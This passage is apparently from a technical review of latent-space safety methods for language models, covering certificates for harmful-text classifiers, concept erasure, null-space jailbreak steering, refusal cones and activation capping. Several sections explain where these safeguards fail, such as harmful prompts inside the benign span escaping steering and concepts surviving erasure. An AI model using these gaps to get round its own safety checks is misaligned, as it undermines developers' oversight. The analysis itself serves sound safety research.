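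Any region that contains a known text scoring below the threshold must fail certification, whatever its shape. The classifiers gave some harmful texts scores of 0.070, 0.002 and 0.003, far below every threshold in the table. The single boxes contained all 10,000 texts, so they had to fail. The sets of smaller boxes might in principle have passed, because the clustering method can leave out isolated activations.

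Kezins and colleagues cite these low scores as confirmation that the failures are real and not produced by the empty space in the boxes. They are right that the classifiers miss harmful texts, but ordinary testing on known examples was enough to find these misses without the box calculation.

The lower threshold made failure almost certain because it equals the lowest score among just 100 of the 10,000 harmful texts. Unless those 100 were unusual, there was only a 1 per cent chance that they included the lowest-scoring text of all 10,000, and so a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the others would score below the threshold.

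### Certificates from Gaussian mixtures

A worst-case test fails because of a single bad text. Kezins and colleagues also offer a probabilistic version, which describes the harmful activations by a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, and computes how much of it the classifier flags. Component c has a weight πc, a mean μc and a covariance matrix Σc, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so the raw scores of component c have mean w·μc + b and variance w·Σcw. The share of the whole mixture above the threshold τ is

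the sum over c of πc · [1 − Φ((t − w·μc − b) / √(w·Σcw))],

where t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is the raw score that corresponds to τ, and Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below a. For a single component whose raw scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the share is 84 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 35 per cent at 0.8.

The next table compares these shares with the results on the 100 harmful texts that Kezins and colleagues used to set the thresholds.

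| Classifier | Mixture flagged, standard threshold | Texts flagged, standard threshold | Mixture flagged, lower threshold | Texts flagged, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The formula is exact for the mixture, but the mixture is only a model of harmful text, and for two of the classifiers its predictions don't match the test results. If Llama's classifier missed 20 per cent of harmful texts at a threshold of 0.80, the chance that 100 random ones would all score at least 0.80 is about two in ten billion. Either the mixture fits the activations badly or the 100 texts are not typical of the 10,000. Counting how many of the 10,000 score above the threshold would show which.

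For BERT, the mixture had only one component with a full covariance matrix, so the certificate depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the known texts' raw scores. Computing it is equivalent to fitting a normal curve to those 10,000 scores and taking the area above the threshold. This explains how BERT could get a rounded 100 per cent at the lower threshold of 0.13 even though at least one known harmful text scored 0.070. The certificate dropped to 55 per cent at 0.48 because that threshold is near the curve's centre, which the two results together imply corresponds to a score of about 0.5.

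Llama's activations have too many dimensions for a full covariance matrix, so Kezins and colleagues ignored correlations between coordinates. They warn that this may understate the spread. For example, two coordinates with variance 1 that always move together, each with weight 1, give a raw score with variance 4, but ignoring the correlation gives 2. If the mean raw score is 1 and the threshold is 0, this error raises the certified share from 69 to 76 per cent.

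Kezins and colleagues state further limitations. A region built from toxic statements provides no certificate for other kinds of harm, such as help with weapons or self-harm. Boxes fit worse as the number of dimensions grows. The certificates cover only the final layer, not the encoder. No method turns a counterexample in latent space back into text.

### New points and the convex hull of old ones

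Had a classifier flagged every known text, its certificate for the hull would have been valid. The benefit would then depend on how often new harmful texts land inside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in spaces of more than about 100 dimensions, new data almost never fall in the convex hull of old data. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is greater than

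2^(d/2) / d

and to 0 if N is smaller. The theorem describes a limit, so it gives only a rough guide for a particular d. By this formula, 10,000 points are about enough for 37 dimensions, while 768 dimensions, as in the standard small version of GPT-2, would require more than 10¹¹² points.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. In a ball of 768 dimensions, 99.96 per cent of the volume lies in the outermost 1 per cent of the radius. A new point is therefore almost always near the surface, where the hull of the old points leaves gaps.

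Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in learned representations. They took the 512-dimensional activations of a pretrained ResNet-18 and kept only 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen coordinates. The table gives the share of test images that fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
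| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues show that the problem depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. Even if real data lie on a curved surface with few dimensions, that does not remove the problem. A circle, for instance, is a one-dimensional curve, but the smallest flat subspace containing it is a plane, and a new point on the circle is never in the hull of earlier points on it.

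Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be taken in a different space. He trained a second network to compress the 128-dimensional activations of small image classifiers into a few numbers and then reconstruct the activations. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in this compressed space most test images lay in the hull of the training images. He also found that closeness to training images predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. But *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

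The reply does not make the certificate valid. A hull in the compressed space corresponds to a curved region among the activations, as Bonnasse-Gahot's own illustrations show. The classifier's raw score is linear in the activations but not in the compressed numbers, so its lowest value over the curved region can lie between the known texts. Testing the corners therefore no longer proves anything about the interior.

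A developer can estimate the coverage of a hull without collecting new texts. *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) discusses an identity that Efron published in 1965. A new random point lies outside the hull of n earlier points exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all n + 1. Since each of the n + 1 points is equally likely to have come last, the chance of landing outside equals the expected share of points that are corners. A linear programme can check whether each known text's activation is a corner, meaning that it is not a weighted average of the others. If nearly all the known texts are corners, nearly all new texts from the same source will land outside the hull.

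### Normalised activations lie on an ellipsoid

In most language models, the hull contains essentially no new texts, no matter how many known texts it is built from. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) that nearly all modern models end with a *normalisation* step, which rescales each activation to a fixed length and so puts them all on the surface of a sphere. Learned weights then stretch and shift the sphere into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse.

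The activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but their midpoint, (3.5, 3.5), has length 4.95. A weighted average of different points on a sphere always lies strictly inside it, so the hull of any number of points on the sphere meets the surface only at those points. Stretching and shifting the sphere does not change this. The activation of every new text also lies on the surface, so it is outside the hull unless it is identical to a known activation.

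GPT-2 and Llama both have a final normalisation step, and a classification layer normally takes its output as input. A small constant in the normalisation formula leaves activations slightly inside the surface, so a new text very close to a known one could still fall in the hull. Otherwise, a certificate for the hull covers only the known texts.

Boxes are larger than hulls and can contain new texts. On a fixed coordinate, the chance that a new text falls outside the range of 9,900 known texts from the same source is 2/9,901. Over 768 coordinates, these chances add up to 15.5 per cent, so on average at least 84 per cent of new texts should fall inside a box with fixed axes. This is close to the 83 per cent measured for GPT-2. For Llama's 4,096 coordinates, the same calculation gives an average of at least 17 per cent. If the coordinates were independent, the expected share would be 44 per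 cent.

Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's 23 per cent to the model spreading harmful content over a vast region. The calculation suggests that the number of dimensions alone may account for most of this result. Fitting the axes to the known texts probably lowered the figure further, because the box then fits those texts more tightly than new ones.

With more texts, coverage improves much faster for boxes than for hulls. About 820,000 known texts would guarantee that a box has an average coverage of 99 per cent in 4,096 dimensions. But a bigger box also contains more benign texts, and the classifier's score at the box's worst corner is lower, so certification is harder. The coverage guarantee also assumes that new texts come from the same source as the known ones, and an attacker has a strong incentive to break that assumption.

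### Activations that no prompt produces

The worst corner of a box combines extreme values from many texts, and it will usually lie off the ellipsoid. For example, the box around (3, 4) and (4, 3) also has corners at (3, 3) and (4, 4), with lengths 4.24 and 5.66, and no text can produce either if all activations have length 5. A sharper test could minimize the score over only the points of the box that lie on the ellipsoid. This would remove some impossible counterexamples, but the known texts that score 0.002 would remain.

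Most points on the ellipsoid also match no text. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts and produce only finitely many activations at their final tokens. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that *steering*, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, almost surely produces activations that match those of no prompt. This holds for random vectors and for the commonly used difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts. Even a vector chosen to produce a match at one token almost surely fails to produce one at the next.

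However, a prompt can escape the classifier without exactly matching a counterexample. If the worst corner of a box scores below the threshold, so do all the points of the box near it, and a prompt that lands on any of them also escapes. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can come to a steered activation. A counterexample in latent space that matches no text may therefore have real texts near it that escape the classifier, or it may have none. The box calculation cannot distinguish these cases.

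The answer also depends on what an attacker controls. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that an attacker who can freely choose the model's input vectors, rather than words, can make the main blocks of a typical language model produce any output vectors before the final normalisation. In a demonstration, they found input vectors from which GPT-2's last layer yields a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that was not in its training data. They note that the theorem does not apply directly to prompts made of ordinary tokens.

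### Recovering a prompt from its activation

Kezins and colleagues say that turning a counterexample back into a prompt is "fundamentally impossible" because one activation is a compressed encoding of the whole text. But compression need not destroy information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in models such as GPT-2 and Llama, different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token. The theorem does not cover BERT, which has a different design.

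1. Fix two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. The operations in the model are smooth enough to make this function *analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series.

2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, which rules out the first possibility.

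3. Training starts from random weights, which land in a set with no volume with probability zero. Steps of gradient descent cannot squeeze a set with volume into one without, so the prompts stay separate after any finite number of steps.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same activation. The smallest distance between activations in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's activations without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Their method tries candidates for the first token until one produces the right activation, then keeps that token and moves on to the next. It needs the activations at every position, whereas a guardrail classifier uses only one. They say that a prompt can in principle be recovered from the last activation alone, but leave an efficient method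 to future work.

The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the proof to a model's output probabilities, repeats the warning about precision. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts outnumber these values once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, so some must share an activation.

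For shorter prompts, Kezins and colleagues therefore met a different obstacle. A long enough search would find a prompt that produced the counterexample if one existed, but usually no prompt produces a worst corner.

### Regions built from rephrasings

Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions of latent space and sentences the *embedding gap*. They studied classifiers that recognise either medical questions or users asking whether they are talking to a machine, a question a chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully. Usually, only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to sentences. Small regions around single sentences are easy to verify but contain hardly any new sentences, and enlarging them to include more makes verification harder.

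To address this, they build each region from one sentence and many variations of it, with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. The resulting boxes were easier to verify and more likely to contain new variations than regions drawn without regard to meaning. Training the classifier to keep its label throughout these boxes made more of them pass verification.

A region can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message in which the writer says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is human. It returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If this sentence's activation lies in the verified region, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often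 such errors occur alongside the share of regions that pass verification.

Once a text has been run through the encoder, the final layer can compute its score directly, so the certificate adds no information about that text, even if the region has the right meaning. The certificate is useful only if there is some other reason to believe that a whole class of unseen texts lands in the region. A Lipschitz constant can supply a proof for small shifts of the embeddings. For rephrasings, Casadio and colleagues generate variations and count how many land in the region, which provides evidence from a sample rather than a proof.

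## Concept directions and subspaces: what removing or fixing them guarantees

Convex regions built from known harmful texts cover few new harmful texts, so some researchers look for a direction in latent space along which a concept varies. If harmfulness had such a direction, one flat boundary could separate harmful activations from harmless ones, and a developer could remove the concept by collapsing the space along that direction. A theorem gives the exact conditions under which removal prevents linear predictors from detecting a concept. It does not cover the nonlinear later layers of a network, and single directions may not capture the concepts that matter for safety.

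### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in latent space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of it:

- In the subspace version, word pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", have vectors that differ in the same direction.
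- In the measurement version, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation predicts the concept. Such a predictor is a *linear probe*.
- In the intervention version, adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts as they were.

Park and colleagues prove how these versions fit together in the last latent space of a language model. Let w(y) be the weight vector of token y, and ignore biases. Softmax then gives

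P(queen) / P(king) = exp((w(queen) − w(king))·z).

Suppose that w(queen) − w(king), w(woman) − w(man) and all similar differences are positive multiples of a single vector g. Then "queen" is more likely than "king" exactly when g·z > 0, and so is "woman" than "man". Every such pair has the same flat boundary, g·z = 0.

Changing the concept without affecting others usually requires a vector other than g. Suppose g = (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is f = (1, 1). Adding g to an activation z raises g·z by 1, but also raises f·z by 1, which makes French words more likely. Adding v = (1, −1) raises g·z by 1 and leaves f·z unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that such a vector changes the odds of the target concept without affecting any concept that can vary independently of it.

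The definition requires the differences between word pairs to be exactly parallel, but trained weights can only approximate this. Park and colleagues found evidence of linear representations for various concepts in LLaMA-2, a 2023 language model. But their theory also assumes that the next word reveals the concept's value, as "queen" reveals gender. No single word reveals whether a request has a harmful purpose, so the theorem does not establish a flat boundary for harmfulness.

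### The choice of inner product

Whether two directions are at right angles depends on the *inner product*, the rule that multiplies two vectors to give a number. Training does not single out the usual inner product. Multiplying every weight vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse of A's transpose leaves all scores the same but can change the angles between concept directions.

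Park and colleagues therefore propose a *causal inner product*, under which concepts that can vary separately are at right angles. In the example, the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) defines one, because g·Mf = 0. It also turns the detecting direction into the steering direction, since Mg = (1, −1) = v. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product does this in any model with enough concepts that can vary separately. In d dimensions, however, the definition leaves d numbers undetermined. They set these numbers using the inverse covariance matrix of the vocabulary's weight vectors, and acknowledge that they have no principled reason to prefer this choice.

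*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same. This matters for guarantees because some properties depend on the choice of coordinates. An invertible linear change of coordinates keeps flat boundaries flat and convex sets convex, but it can change the angle between two directions, so a claim that two concepts are independent because their directions are at right angles may no longer hold.

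### Categories as polytopes

Many concepts have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) represent a feature such as "is an animal" by its own vector. A category with several values then becomes a polytope with one corner per value. If no corner lies in the flat subspace through the others, the polytope is a *simplex*, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four. They estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words, in the language model Gemma, and later added LLaMA-3.

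*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same right angles and polytopes appear "practically everywhere", including where the theory says they should not. Basic geometry makes this plausible, since four random points in three or more dimensions almost always form a tetrahedron, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of a right angle. Finding a simplex is therefore weak evidence that a model organises a category in this way, unless arbitrary groups of words fail to produce one.

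### Linear erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear predictors of a concept can achieve no lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The theorem covers all *convex* losses, for which the penalty at an average of several predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. These include cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Removing a concept in this sense does not require a theory of how the network arranges it.

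1. Suppose the class means are equal. Convexity implies that a predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. For a linear predictor, this average prediction is the prediction at the class mean. Since the means are equal, it is the same for every class, and the predictor can do no better than a constant guess.

2. Suppose the class means differ. At the best constant guess under cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the predictor's weights depends on the differences between the means and is not zero. A small change in the weights therefore lowers the loss below that of any constant guess.

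Many maps make the means equal. LEACE is the affine map that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

r(z) = z − S⁺PS(z − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation and S rescales the space so that the data have variance 1 in every direction in which they vary. P projects onto the subspace that the rescaled differences between class means span, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two classes whose means differ by δ, and with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula becomes

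r(z) = z − δ · [δ·Σ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δ·Σ⁻¹δ].

The fraction is a single number, so LEACE moves each activation along δ.

For example, let activations have the form (a, a + c), where a and c are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability and c is the class. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Setting the second coordinate to zero would make the means equal, with a mean squared change of 2 in the activations. LEACE instead subtracts c from the second coordinate, mapping (a, a + c) to (a, a), with a mean squared change of only 1.

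Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only slightly, from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

### Four points that linear erasure leaves unchanged

Suppose class 1 has activations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class 0 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally likely. Both class means are (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every point where it is. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0.

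Two ReLU neurons in the next layer can recover the class by computing |z₁ + z₂|, which is 2 for class 1 and 0 for class 0. A linear probe on that layer would detect the concept perfectly. Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE to every layer in turn, which they call *concept scrubbing*. This would remove the new difference in means, but a layer can still use the class while computing something else.

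Even a linear classifier can beat guessing in accuracy here. The rule "class 1 if z₁ + z₂ > 1" labels three of the four points correctly, while a constant guess gets two. This does not contradict the theorem, because the number of errors is not a convex loss. But the description of LEACE as preventing "all linear classifiers" from detecting a concept is too strong if detection means above-chance accuracy.

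The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. New data from the same source have slightly different means. With 5,000 examples in each class, sampling error leaves a gap of roughly 0.02 standard deviations in a typical coordinate.

### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

Erasure hides a concept from every classifier only if the erased activations are statistically independent of the concept. For the four points, keeping only z₁ achieves this, because z₁ is 1 half the time and −1 half the time in both classes. However, (1, 1) and (1, −1) then become indistinguishable.

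*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that perfectly erasing a concept A from an activation X leaves at most H(X|A) bits of information about X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The four points carry 2 bits, of which the class accounts for 1, so at most 1 bit can remain, and z₁ retains exactly that. The proof assumes finitely many possible activations, each occurring in only one class. For some data, the limit may be unattainable.

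Real activations rarely have such a convenient coordinate. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) wrote in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that the general problem "remains largely an open problem". Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier methods in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, using BERT representations with gender or race as the concept. After the best of these methods, nonlinear classifiers still detected the concept 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance. Their own method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only for independent variables. It brought detection close to chance, but often removed a considerable amount of other information.

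Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this loss. They train an encoder to produce an erased activation and a decoder to reconstruct the original from the erased activation and the concept's value. In the four-point example, z₁ and the class together determine z₂, so a decoder could restore every point. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the erased activation is independent of the concept, no classifier can detect the concept and no other information is lost unnecessarily. On the biographies, with gender detection at about 56 per cent, roughly chance, professions could still be predicted with about 74 per cent accuracy after their method was applied. Obliviator preserved 61 per cent accuracy with profession labels and 56 per cent without them.

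The theorem describes an ideal result that training may not reach. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. In practice, researchers check erasure by training new classifiers to recover the concept, but even if these fail, a better classifier might still succeed. Measures of dependence have a similar limit. Akbari and colleagues assume the dependence is reasonably smooth, because a sufficiently complicated function can find apparent patterns in any finite sample.

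Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### Erasing correlated concepts

A concept can also survive linear erasure within subgroups. Suppose that half of the harmful messages to a help desk concern chemistry, compared with a tenth of the harmless ones. Suppose also that harmful and harmless messages on the same topic have the same mean activation, m for chemistry and n for other topics. The overall means are then 0.5m + 0.5n for harmful messages and 0.1m + 0.9n for harmless ones. They differ by

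0.4(m − n),

which is zero only if m = n. In that case, chemistry messages also have the same mean activation as all others, and linear predictors lose their information about the topic.

He et al. prove that this conflict arises for any two associated binary concepts. For example, if an eraser hides harmfulness across all messages but preserves a linear signal of the topic, harmfulness must remain linearly detectable within at least one topic.

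They tested LEACE on four image models with 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. Information about the erased attribute remained within groups in all four models. They then studied chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube. After LEACE, an attacker who used only the erased activations did worse at identifying patients with tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, although an ordinary audit would have counted the attacker's poor result as a success.

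In the biographies, the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession was 0.198 before erasure. LEACE lowered it to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased activations. LEACE had made the mean activations for men and women equal overall, but not within each profession.

### Null-space steering

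Instead of removing a concept, a developer can steer activations towards refusal when a prompt is harmful. Adding the same refusal vector to every activation also makes the model refuse harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, avoid this by restricting the change to directions that benign activations do not use. Their method replaces an activation z with

z + λBPz.

P projects onto the *null space* of a sample of benign activations, the set of directions at right angles to all of them. For any activation z in the sample, Pz = 0, so steering does not change it. Sheng and colleagues then choose the matrix B by least squares so that BPz is close to a refusal vector r for a sample of harmful prompts. λ sets the steering strength.

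Suppose the benign sample contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmful sample contains only (1, 1, 2). P keeps only the third coordinate, so we can choose B to make the change equal to λ(z₃/2)r. This moves the harmful activation by λr and leaves the benign ones unchanged.

The protection is exact for the sampled benign activations and for their span, which includes every weighted sum of them, even with negative weights. For instance, the activation (2, 5, 0) stays unchanged although it lies far outside the sample's convex hull. This is an advantage over certificates that cover only the convex hull. If all benign activations lie in a k-dimensional subspace through the origin, k linearly independent samples are enough to protect them all.

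Other benign activations change a little. For example, (2, 5, 0.1) moves by 0.05λr. The change is at most λ times the largest singular value of BP times the activation's distance from the span. Sheng and colleagues therefore claim only approximate preservation for benign prompts in general.

Two practical conditions weaken the result further. A large benign sample may use every direction at least slightly, which leaves no null space. A developer can then treat little-used directions as unused, but steering will slightly change even the sampled activations. Sheng and colleagues also typically take each sample from a prompt's last token. If the steering also applies to other tokens, it may change their activations, and attention can carry those changes to the last token in later layers.

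The method's exact guarantee protects helpfulness but not safety. If a harmful prompt has activation (3, 1, 0), which lies in the benign span, it receives no steering, however large λ is. For harmful prompts outside the span, the steering towards refusal depends on how well a least-squares fit generalizes to new prompts.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same constraint to models that accept images. In plots for one such model, MiniGPT-4, benign activations stayed close to where they started, while malicious ones moved towards refusal. The plots suggest that the method works as intended on the inputs shown, but they do not bound its effect on other inputs.

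### Refusal cones

Steering methods often use a single refusal vector, and earlier research suggested that a single direction determines whether a model refuses. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole *cones* of directions that influence refusal. A cone here is the set of all vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the vectors bᵢ are at right angles to one another and the numbers λᵢ are not negative and not all zero. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane.

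Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. These models predate the frontier systems of 2026. Within the Qwen family, larger models appeared to support higher-dimensional cones.

These cones are convex by definition, but whether every direction in them influences refusal has to be tested. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and found that more of them had only a weak effect in cones with more dimensions. They note that directions near the edges tend to fail first. The average effect across a cone is therefore a poor guide to the effect of its worst direction.

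Directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily independent either. When Wollschläger and colleagues changed activations along one refusal direction, a second direction at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers. They then searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way and found several, which suggests that more than one mechanism controls refusal. Suitable input text could also affect one of these directions, so they are not merely a product of editing activations.

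It is hard to base a guarantee on fixing one direction, because the activation can still vary along others. For example, holding its component along (1, 0) constant places no limit on its component along (0, 1). Fixing the whole five-dimensional subspace would be stronger, but Wollschläger and colleagues cannot rule out that other regions also influence refusal.

### Curved features

Some concepts may need more than one direction to describe them, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) mentions research on such features. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, with Sunday at (1, 0). Removing the first coordinate leaves the days at heights 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78. These are all different, so a later layer can still identify every day.

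Removing the whole plane would work, and LEACE would do this because the means of the seven days span two dimensions. Curvature is a greater obstacle to steering. The vector that moves Sunday to Monday moves Wednesday to a point 1.76 from the centre, well off the circle. Linear erasure fails when the classes form two concentric circles, such as harmless activations at radius 1 and harmful ones at radius 2. Their means coincide, but a nonlinear classifier can still separate them by their distance from the centre.

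In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) define a concept as a *manifold*, a set that may curve and may have fewer dimensions than the space around it, rather than assuming it is a straight line. They compressed the activations of four image models into fewer dimensions and looked for dense clusters. In a test of how well different definitions could be used to compare models, theirs did better than linear alternatives. This supports the more flexible definition but does not establish that the concepts are curved, because flat subspaces are also manifolds. The compression can also distort the shapes of the clusters.

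A steering experiment by Simai and colleagues suggests that straight lines can still be good approximations for moderate changes. They used the language model Qwen2.5-7B to continue prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Without steering, the average toxicity score was 0.163. Their nonlinear method lowered it to 0.074. Steering in a straight line, by adding a fixed vector, lowered it to 0.076, with slightly less fluent and less relevant text. With stronger steering, the nonlinear method reduced toxicity more than the fixed vector did (0.018 compared with 0.029 at the strongest setting), but its text was then slightly less fluent.

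### Detection, use and exclusivity

Researchers often conflate three claims about a concept direction, each of which needs separate evidence: that a linear probe can detect the concept, that the model uses the direction, and that nothing else encodes the concept.

A probe's accuracy on new data supports only the claim about detection, and even an accurate probe may respond to something other than the concept. In an example from Park and colleagues, French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe for gender could partly learn to detect French.

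To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change that direction and observe the output. Belrose and colleagues did this in BERT by erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers, but the erasure did the most damage in layer 11 of 12. A concept may therefore matter most in a different layer from the one where it is easiest to detect.

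They also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model used something in the erased subspace, but the size of the increase is harder to interpret. In Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is higher than the 2.66 that would result from guessing tokens by their overall frequency. Such guessing requires no information about parts of speech in the context, so losing that information cannot account for the whole increase.

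Neither kind of experiment shows that nothing else carries the concept. A model may use one direction and have another available, as with the independent refusal directions, or the concept may remain in a product of coordinates that no linear probe detects. A monitor may need only to detect the concept reliably on the inputs it receives, but guaranteeing that a model cannot act on the concept requires ruling out every other way the model could carry it. No finite set of failed probes can do that without further assumptions about the data.

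## Holding a language model's activations inside a learned safe set

A developer can restrict a model's activations even without ruling out every way the model might represent a concept. The developer learns a region of latent space, the *safe set*, from examples of good and bad behaviour. While the model runs, a program checks each activation and moves any outside the region back towards it. Some methods enforce the region's boundary exactly and others only approximately, but even exact enforcement does not guarantee that the resulting text is safe.

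### One half-space along an assistant axis

The simplest safe set is a single half-space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used one to keep language models in their usual role. They had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged each character's activations. The *assistant axis* v points from the average over all characters to the model's average activation during ordinary replies. A low v·z means the activation z is far from the model's normal behaviour.

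Anthropic, whose Fellows programme supported the work, calls the method *activation capping*. It replaces z with

z + max(0, τ − v·z) v,

where τ is a threshold and v has length 1. If v = (1, 0) and τ = 5, the activation (2, 3) becomes (5, 3), while (6, 3) stays where it is. This is the smallest move into the half-space, and afterwards v·z ≥ τ holds exactly, whatever the prompt.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 responses. They capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, with a separate axis for each layer. On 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to adopt a persona, harmful replies fell by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall substantially. Lu and colleagues chose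 the layers and the threshold using these same prompts and tests, so the reduction on new prompts could be smaller.

More than 40 per cent of the harmful replies therefore remained, even though every capped activation satisfied the inequality. One likely reason is that the axis measures resemblance to an assistant, which is only moderately related to harm. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52 between a reply's position on the axis and the rate of harmful replies in the next turn. The characters "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

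### The Safety Polytope

A safe set with several faces can exclude several kinds of harm. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) presents SaP, short for Safety Polytope, a method that learns such a set from examples labelled safe or unsafe.

SaP is motivated by constrained reinforcement learning. If several policies each keep their expected costs within set limits, any random mixture of them does too, so known safe policies generate a convex set of safe ones. This does not prove that safe activations form a polytope, because the argument concerns averages over whole runs of a policy, whereas SaP restricts single activations.

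SaP works in four steps.

1. Collect activations. Chen and colleagues ran each model on adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and recorded the activation at layer 20 for every token of the reply. All tokens of an unsafe reply get the label unsafe, and all tokens of a safe reply get the label safe.

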